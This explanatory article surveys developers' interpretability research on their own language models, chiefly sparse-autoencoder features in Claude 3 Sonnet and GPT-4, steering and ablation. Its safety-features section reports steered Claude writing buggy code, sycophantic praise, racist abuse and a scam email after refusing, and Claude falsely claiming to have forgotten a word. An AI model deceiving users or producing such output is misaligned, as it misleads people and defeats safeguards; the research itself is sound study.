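# Interpretability studies of deployed language models by their own developers

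## What developers can see inside their own models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, this requires the weights, the billions of numbers set in training that the model uses to compute its output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their commercial models private, so their own staff do nearly all the research on the insides of those models. In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which it was selling at the time, and in June OpenAI published a study of GPT-4. By 2025 developers had begun to examine the insides of their strongest models before release.

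### From words to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all deployed language models are transformers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3). Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and work on each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function,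 scales a fixed output vector by the result, and adds that to the token's vector.

Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. The numbers a network computes at one layer for one token are its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

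An invented model that represents each token with only two numbers illustrates the whole process. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the table tracks the vector of the last token, "is".

| Stage | What it adds | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector of "is" | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Attention layer, bringing information from "capital" and "France" | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
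| MLP layer with one neuron | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

The neuron multiplies the first number by 2 and subtracts 1. The result, 1, is positive, so the nonlinear function leaves it unchanged, and the neuron adds 1 times its output vector, (0, 2). To predict the next word, the model multiplies the numbers in the final vector by the matching numbers in each word's stored vector and adds the products (a dot product). If "Paris" has the stored vector (1, 1) and "French" has (2, 0), their scores are 3 and 2. If the vocabulary has only these two words, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives "Paris" 73% and "French" 27%.

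Real vectors are much longer. Elhage and colleagues report that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions through which they must communicate by 100 to one. A developer's researchers can record the value of every neuron and dimension for any prompt, but it is hard to know what those values mean.

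### Why single neurons are hard to read

The individual numbers in the residual stream carry no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and adjust every layer that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Neurons look more promising. The nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which sometimes leads training to line concepts up with them. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

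Most of the developers' tools depend on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, sets out. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, called features, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in its direction. A feature may lie along a single neuron or spread over thousands. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only approximately at right angles.

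A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a mathematical result that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others seem slightly active too.

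Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a case small enough to check by hand, with three concepts (red, green and blue) in two dimensions. Point them 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{red} = (1, 0), \quad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Any color is then a sum of the three vectors, each scaled by the amount of that color present. The dot product of a vector with the red direction measures how much red it contains. Pure red gives readings of 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue. The two false readings are interference, and a ReLU, a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them. Red and green together give the vector (½, √3/2), with readings of ½ for red, ½ for green and −1 for blue. After the ReLU, only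 red and green remain, each at half strength.

The scheme fails when all three colors are present. Full red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), so white is indistinguishable from black, and a dark red of (⅓, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon of (1, ⅔, ⅔). But if at most two colors are present, each vector corresponds to exactly one color. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many concepts a network can represent may occur at once. Text plausibly meets this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with Korean or HTTP requests.

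Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove bounds on how many features can be active at once in an idealized network where each feature is either on or off and the features' directions are well spread out. With d dimensions and n features, the network can recover every combination of up to about √d active features, and almost every random combination of up to about d/log n. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about a hundred and several hundred, respectively. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for some families of tasks a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

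Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements, using very small networks. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

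A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron even though no feature directions overlap.

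In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of a sparse autoencoder, the tool developers built to find directions in superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and called superposition the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the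 open model Llama-3.1-8B fires in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results weaken the old claim that neurons are hopeless to interpret. They matter less for the developers' tools than the papers' titles suggest, because many of those tools look for directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons. That search makes sense whether or not the neurons that write to the stream are easy to interpret. The results also depend on model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest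 of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Switching parts off and turning them up

If a direction or neuron is active whenever the text mentions Paris, the model may rely on it, or it may be a by-product that nothing later uses. To find out, researchers intervene while the model runs, in one of two basic ways.

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero. Ablating the neuron in the invented model above changes the final vector from (1, 2) to (1, 0). "Paris" then scores 1 and "French" 2, so their probabilities swap to 27% and 73%. This shows that the neuron was responsible for the answer. Steering sets a component, or a whole direction, to a value the researcher chooses. Setting the same neuron to 3 instead of 1 changes the final vector to (1, 6), which raises the probability of "Paris" above 99%.

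The same operations work on real models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weaker neurons of an open model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on code functions that add numbers. They steered the model by setting this feature to five times its maximum activation while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and wrote that the function returns a sum.

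Steering and ablation can both mislead. Steering a feature to five times its maximum puts the model in a state it does not reach by itself, so the test shows that a direction can drive a behavior but not how often it does. Ablating a component may have no effect because another component does the same job, which makes a part that normally matters look unimportant.

### Families, snapshots and private weights

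Each of these measurements applies to one set of weights, and companies sell models in families of several sizes. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, lists the three Claude 3 models at launch: Opus, the largest, at $15 per million input tokens, Sonnet at $3 and Haiku at $0.25. The 2024 study examined Sonnet, the middle model. By November 2026 the range in Anthropic's *Models overview* ran from Fable 5.2 at $8, through Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, down to Haiku 5.5 at $0.10. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the classes differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, and at what price and speed, rather than in subject.

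Models in the same family have different weights, so researchers who find a feature in Haiku have to search for it again in Opus. But different product names don't always mean different networks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

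A model also changes during training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during this process. Each further training step changes the weights, so a direction measured in an early snapshot may have shifted, or come to do something else, in the version customers get.

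How much a model changes between the snapshot studied and the released version has to be measured. In open models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of finetuned models (models given further training) with those of their base versions and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This suggests that findings made on a snapshot may still hold after release, though it is weaker evidence than a check on the released model itself. Templeton and colleagues avoided the problem by studying the same finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using.

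Outsiders can send text to a commercial model and receive text back, but they cannot record its activations or ablate its neurons. Published studies only partly make up for this. Templeton and colleagues state that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that for this reason they left out the model's size, removed the units from certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Without the size, a reader cannot work out how many features they found per dimension, or how much a similar study of a larger model would cost. Independent researchers therefore use open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and the argument over neurons has been based almost entirely on those. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) regretted that nobody outside the labs can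 tell whether the Goodfire results hold for the labs' own models, but thought it reasonable that some of the results would.

Readers thus have to take the developers' studies largely as published, and how much they can conclude depends on which models the researchers studied and how thoroughly. A study may examine the flagship model or a cheaper one from the same family, the released weights or an earlier snapshot, and may take place soon after customers began using the model or much later. It may cover one layer or all of them, use a few chosen prompts or a broad sample, and account for most of what the network computes or only a small part.

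## Claude 3 Sonnet: finding concepts in one layer

Templeton and colleagues set out to list the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet represents in the residual stream halfway through the network. They published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024 and put a version on a preprint server in May 2026. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, had already produced readable features from a one-layer transformer, but nobody knew whether it would work on a commercial model. In its announcement of the result, Anthropic compared the increase in size to going from "a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V".

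The researchers chose the residual stream partly to reduce computing costs, since it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

### How the autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is the sum of a few features from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder, a small network separate from the language model, is trained to learn that list from examples. It works in three steps.

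First, the researchers run text through Sonnet and record the activation vector *x* at the middle layer for each token. They multiply all the vectors by one constant so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions, D. In a model with 10,000 dimensions, a typical vector would then have a length of about 100. This scaling lets the same training settings work on models of different sizes.

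Second, an encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of D weights for feature *i*, and $b_i$ is a single number. When $b_i$ is negative, it sets a threshold that $e_i \cdot x$ must exceed for the feature to be active. Most features therefore have an activation of exactly zero on most tokens.

Third, a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

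$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature has its own decoder vector $d_i$, also D numbers long, and this is the feature's direction in activation space. The vector $b^{dec}$ is a constant that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts the encoder weights, the decoder vectors and the constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the recorded activations:

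$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and the team used 5 for Sonnet. The penalty includes $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the same team, describes including this length as the most important change to the training method since the one-layer study, which had fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1.

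The three-color example from the theory of superposition shows how the two terms of the loss conflict. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature each for red, green and blue, and uses the color vectors as its decoder vectors. For pure red, x is (1, 0). If only the red feature is active, with strength *f*, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. With λ at 0.2, a perfect reconstruction (f = 1) has a loss of 0.2, while f = 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Training therefore settles on 0.9, which slightly understates the red. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it significantly harmed their results. In this simple case, shrinkage lowers the strength of every active feature by λ/2, and a concept weaker than λ/2 gets no activation at all.

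The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Red and green together make yellow, at (½, √3/2). To rebuild yellow in full, the autoencoder can use the red and green features at strength 1 each, with a penalty of 2λ, or a fourth feature that points straight at yellow, with a penalty of λ. If yellow is common and there is room for another feature, the autoencoder learns the one for yellow. The Sonnet autoencoders behaved the same way. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The team calls this feature splitting, and it means the number of features for a subject depends on the size of the autoencoder as well as on the language model.

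Anthropic published figures showing the effect of λ on autoencoders with 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer research model.

| λ | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Model's performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

The last column shows how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt vectors replace the real ones. Raising λ, the penalty on feature activity, produces a copy that uses fewer features but is less accurate. No value of λ is the correct one, so the researchers picked the one that gave them the most useful features.

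### Three sizes, and how to pay for them

The team trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Sonnet. In all three, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A few hundred features thus replace a much longer vector of meaningless values, but up to 35% of the variance is left out. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared the figure of 300 with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active features for most models. Joseph Bloom replied that the true number might be very high, in which case the rule of thumb would be wrong.

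Larger autoencoders also take more compute to train. The compute depends mainly on the number of features and the number of training steps, and is proportional to their product. Training one million features for 200,000 steps takes as much compute as training two million features for 100,000 steps. More features can describe more concepts, but with fewer steps, each feature's direction gets less training.

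To find the best split, the researchers borrowed a method that developers use to plan the training of language models. They trained many autoencoders with different combinations of feature count and training steps. The lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute multiplied it by roughly the same factor. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. These patterns, called scaling laws, let developers choose settings for a large run from a series of small ones. The team used them to set the number of steps for its largest autoencoder and to narrow the range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) that it had to try.

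These scaling laws predict the loss, which is only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Anthropic had warned a month earlier that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the features "may break down at sufficient scale." One symptom that did appear with size was dead features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Autoencoder | Features | Dead | Live features |
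|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but about 12 times as many that ever activate. The rest are called dead features, and they had made up fewer than 1% of the total in the team's earlier runs on small models. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead features, and in a later update Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described a revised procedure in which each feature has its own activation threshold.

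### Checking what a feature responds to

The directions an autoencoder finds, called features, have no labels. To name one, researchers look at the passages that activate it most and guess what they have in common, or ask a language model to guess. A feature that activates on a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge might respond to the bridge, to San Francisco, or to bridges in general.

The team tested four features closely: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries, and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, it took about 1,000 passages covering the full range of activation strengths and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well each passage fitted the proposed meaning. The passages with strong activations all fitted well. Weak activations were less reliable, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly for other San Francisco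 landmarks. Because one Claude model was rating the features of another, the researchers also checked a number of the ratings by hand.

This test measures specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had trouble finding a good way to measure sensitivity, or how often the feature is active when the concept is present. They made one basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese. In each language, the bridge feature was the most active feature on average. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anyone who wanted to use a feature as an alarm would need to know its sensitivity, because a feature that is active only when the concept is present could still miss most instances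 of it.

The researchers also tested whether the autoencoder had found anything they could not have read directly from neurons. They compared the activations of a random sample of features from the 1M autoencoder with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. When the researchers looked at the best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance in meaning. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activations of each on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

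These results show that most of the features did not simply correspond to single neurons. They are weaker evidence on whether neurons are unreadable, because the test judged a neuron only by the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap later considered a neuron's output as well.

The more abstract features took more investigation. One was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code, so it might have represented spelling mistakes or Python errors. In tests, it fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence about walking directions. It also fired on code that divided by zero and on calls that gave a function an invalid input. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. The feature for functions that add numbers was active even when a function only called another function that did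 the adding.

### Turning features up and down

To test whether the features also affect the model's behavior, the team steered the model by changing the value of a chosen feature. At the middle layer, it split each activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, the part the autoencoder failed to capture. It set the feature to a fixed value in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and ran the later layers on the result. It did this for every token, and expressed the fixed values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the training data.

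With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. With the code error feature at three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message for a correct addition function. At minus five times, it predicted the result that the function with the misspelled variable would have produced without the bug. When the researchers added a marker for a new line of input to the end of that prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though they note that this last result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

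These experiments support the researchers' names for the features. They had named each feature only from text that activated it, and then increased its activation on text where it was inactive. If a name had been wrong, the model's behavior would usually have changed in a way they didn't predict.

To get interesting results, however, the team typically had to raise a feature's activation above the maximum seen in the training data, perhaps because related features are usually active together and the experiment changes only one. At around 100 times that maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. In a gentler test that Anthropic reported on the four-layer research model, Jack Lindsey switched off or doubled features that were already active and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They worsened significantly more than they did after changes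 of similar size in other directions. This suggests that later layers use the feature directions, at least in a small model.

### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

The same features can show some of the steps between a question and its answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and it correctly answered "Sacramento". To do this, the model has to connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, the team with California, and California with its capital.

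Several hundred features may be active on each token, and most have little to do with the answer. The researchers could have switched off each feature in turn, but every such ablation requires another run of the model. They used a cheaper estimate called attribution. They picked a rival answer, "Albany", and looked at the difference between the model's scores for the two words. The attribution of feature *i* is

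$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x \left( s_{\text{Sacramento}} - s_{\text{Albany}} \right)$$

where *s* is a word's score and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient, a list of how much the difference would change with a tiny increase in each dimension of *x*. The formula multiplies the strength of the feature by how much its direction favors one answer over the other.

In the invented two-dimensional model of the last section, the final vector was (1, 2), the score of "Paris" was the sum of the two numbers, and the score of "French" was twice the first. The difference between the scores is the second number minus the first, so its gradient is (−1, 1). A feature of strength 2 in the direction (0, 1) therefore has an attribution of 2. Removing the feature lowers the difference by the same amount, from 1 to −1. The estimate is exact because both scores are weighted sums of the vector's numbers. In Sonnet,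 half of the network lies between the middle layer and the answer, so attribution is an approximation. On the two prompts that the team checked in full, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true effects of ablation, compared with 0.12 for plain activation strength.

The five features whose removal most weakened the model's prediction of "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Most of them would be hard to find in a list of the most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and a feature for the Los Angeles area code 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, while attribution identified eight of those ten.

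The team then checked whether the effects of these features depended on the question, and not just on the subject of Kobe Bryant. It asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Another test used a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and then "feels" something. The two features with the largest effects represented a wish to be alone and sadness.

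Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With a different rival answer, the method sometimes found features that related only vaguely to trivia questions or places. On other prompts it found little besides features of the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting computation happened before or after the one layer they studied. They showed that these concepts were present in the middle of the network and influenced the answer, but not the order in which the model computed them or which one led to which.

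### Features related to deception, weapons and bias

Much of the interest in the paper came from safety-related features, which the researchers had to find among millions of others. The simplest method was to write a prompt about a subject and see which features it activated. Often the most active ones responded to punctuation or to particular words, so the team also compared sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on every relevant prompt and inactive on the others. For example, to find a feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they discarded features that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift.

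They found features for security flaws in code, biological weapons, scam emails, sycophantic praise, racist claims, secrecy, and characters who bide their time while hiding their strength. Many of these had the expected effects when the team turned them up:

- With the feature for unsafe code at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a memory bug that it normally avoids.
- With sycophantic praise at the same level, it told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that the saying was brilliant. By default it had explained that the phrase is old.
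- With the scam email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a message asking for a million dollars, after refusing the same request without steering.
- A feature for hatred and slurs, at twenty times its maximum, made it alternate between racist abuse and condemnation of itself for writing it.

In one case, however, amplifying a feature made Claude more honest. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input, but Claude said that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

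Other features concerned how the model describes itself. One responded to dialogue and to assistants, and when the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum, Claude said that it was a person. Questions such as "What is it like to be you?" activated features for ghosts and souls, for robots, and for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. These activations don't show what the model believes or wants because, as the researchers point out, a model might use a feature for emotions to say that it has none.

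The researchers were cautious about all of these safety-related features. Training on a broad sample of human writing exposes a model to many stories of betrayal and flattery, so they expected it to represent such things. They thought it more useful to ask *when* a feature becomes active, for instance whether the deception feature is active while the model answers an ordinary user. They state that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

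The paper makes only a small comparison between features and simpler ways of steering the model. For seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, the researchers used one or two example texts to build a direction without the autoencoder, subtracting the average activation on contrasting texts from the average on texts about the concept. In two cases, this direction steered the model about as well as the feature did. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature worked. The comparison favors features because the simpler method had so few examples, and the researchers say that with more it might do as well or better. The strongest argument for the autoencoder is that it finds concepts no one thought to look for, such as the internal conflict feature in the forgetting experiment.

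### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the paper appeared, visitors to Claude's website could click a bridge logo and talk to a version of Sonnet steered by turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives some typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it told of a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a May 24 post, Willison (2024) recorded a recipe in which the cook gently wipes away the fog and pours melted chocolate over the bridge. The demonstration ended after about 24 hours.

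Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden prompt or further training on examples to make the model play a part. It described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise, but it led the model to bring up the bridge in answer to most questions, relevant or not. The demonstration made steering easy to understand, but it was not evidence that a developer could use the technique to improve a product.

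### Steering against bias

Five months later, Anthropic tested this in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the 34M autoencoder that related to social bias, political views and neutrality. They steered the model with each one, at factors between −20 and 20, and gave it standard multiple-choice tests. Two of the tests, on general knowledge (MMLU) and medical research (PubMedQA), showed whether steering damaged the model's abilities. The others measured bias against social groups and answers to questions about abortion and immigration.

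Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's scores on the knowledge tests. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered a mixture of "he" and "she". With the feature for awareness of gender bias at 5, it chose "she" and added that nursing had historically been a female profession. At 12, its completion left out the nurse and rambled about the number of women who teach in elementary schools. Some of the most striking demonstrations in the original paper, including the bridge at ten times its maximum and the hate feature at twenty, used values outside the range of −5 to 5.

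Steering within the range changed the answers, often in the expected direction. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. But two kinds of results were unexpected.

A feature's name did not always predict the direction of its effect. Turning up the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have dwelt so much on gender that its answers scored as more biased. Features are named for the texts that activate them, and a text about discrimination may condemn it, be an example of it or simply report on it.

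The other was that features affected subjects they had no obvious connection to. The same gender feature raised the score for age bias by 13%. The feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. The first paper's steering experiments could easily miss this, because the researchers checked a few answers for the change they had predicted and did not look systematically for changes elsewhere.

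Turning up either a feature for neutrality and impartiality or one for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores for all nine kinds of bias on the main test. Setting the multiple perspectives feature to 5 lowered the score by 17% for age and 7% for disability, while accuracy on the bias test stayed about the same. Turning up the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

As an alternative to steering, Durmus et al. tried telling the model what views to hold. Across five prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, a wider spread than steering any single feature had produced. Prompting had side effects too, as the abortion prompts moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. The prompt for a general opponent of abortion also produced more anti-abortion answers than the one for a strong opponent (83% against 68%). The researchers drew no firm conclusion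 about which method is better. Prompting takes almost no effort, while steering first requires an autoencoder with millions of features.

The experiment covered only 29 features out of millions and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question. It also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, and steering only during the answer might have caused fewer side effects. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) soon reported similar problems in a small open model, Phi-3 Mini. Steering made that model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those benchmarks, so refusals did not explain the lower scores. Anthropic's team later studied whether features could help detect unwanted content. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues began their report on that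 work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by conceding that many of the hoped-for benefits of features "have not yet been realized."

### Limits of the method

Some of the weaknesses that Templeton and colleagues list come from choices they could reverse. They trained their autoencoders on text resembling Sonnet's pretraining data, with no images and none of the conversations between a user and an assistant that Anthropic uses in post-training. The passages they used to interpret the features came from two public collections of web pages, books and other text, and also lacked such conversations. Features specific to Claude's behavior as an assistant could therefore be missing or have misleading names. The researchers were somewhat reassured that features learned from plain text also worked on pictures and in chat prompts. Even in ordinary text, the 34M autoencoder did not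 capture everything. It had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Sonnet can name all of them.

Cross-layer superposition is harder to fix. Training does little to keep a feature within one layer, so a model may compute part of it in one layer and part in the next. Since the residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, an autoencoder in the middle can capture a feature that several of those layers built together, but not what later layers will add. A feature that is only partly computed at that point may look meaningless or seem to mean something else.

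The main difficulty is that there is no list of the concepts Sonnet really uses against which to check the autoencoder's list. The researchers could measure reconstruction error and sparsity exactly, but they had no score for whether people could understand the features or whether the features matched the model's own computation. Improving the measurable results can make the features harder to interpret, as happened when the team tried a different form of the sparsity penalty. The team could not explain why.

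## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: OpenAI's sparse autoencoders

On June 6, 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4. The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), focuses on the training method and on two problems that Anthropic had also faced, shrinkage and dead features. The work came from the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, are among the paper's nine authors, and Willison noted that both had left OpenAI within the month before publication.

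### Keeping the k strongest features

The Sonnet autoencoders limited the number of active features indirectly, through a penalty with weight λ. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and set the number directly. Their k-sparse autoencoder, a design from 2013, computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\left(W^{enc}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec} f(x) + b$$

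Each row of $W^{enc}$ holds one feature's encoder weights, each column of $W^{dec}$ holds its decoder vector, and *b* is a constant vector. The main training loss is just the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

This removes the cause of shrinkage. In the three-color example, a penalty with λ at 0.2 made the red feature settle at 0.9 instead of 1. Without the penalty, the loss is (1 − f)², which is smallest at f = 1. The researchers checked the effect on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. They kept each autoencoder's choice of active features and searched for the strengths that best rebuilt the activations. For autoencoders trained with a penalty, but not for k-sparse ones, the best strengths were on average higher than those the encoder had computed.

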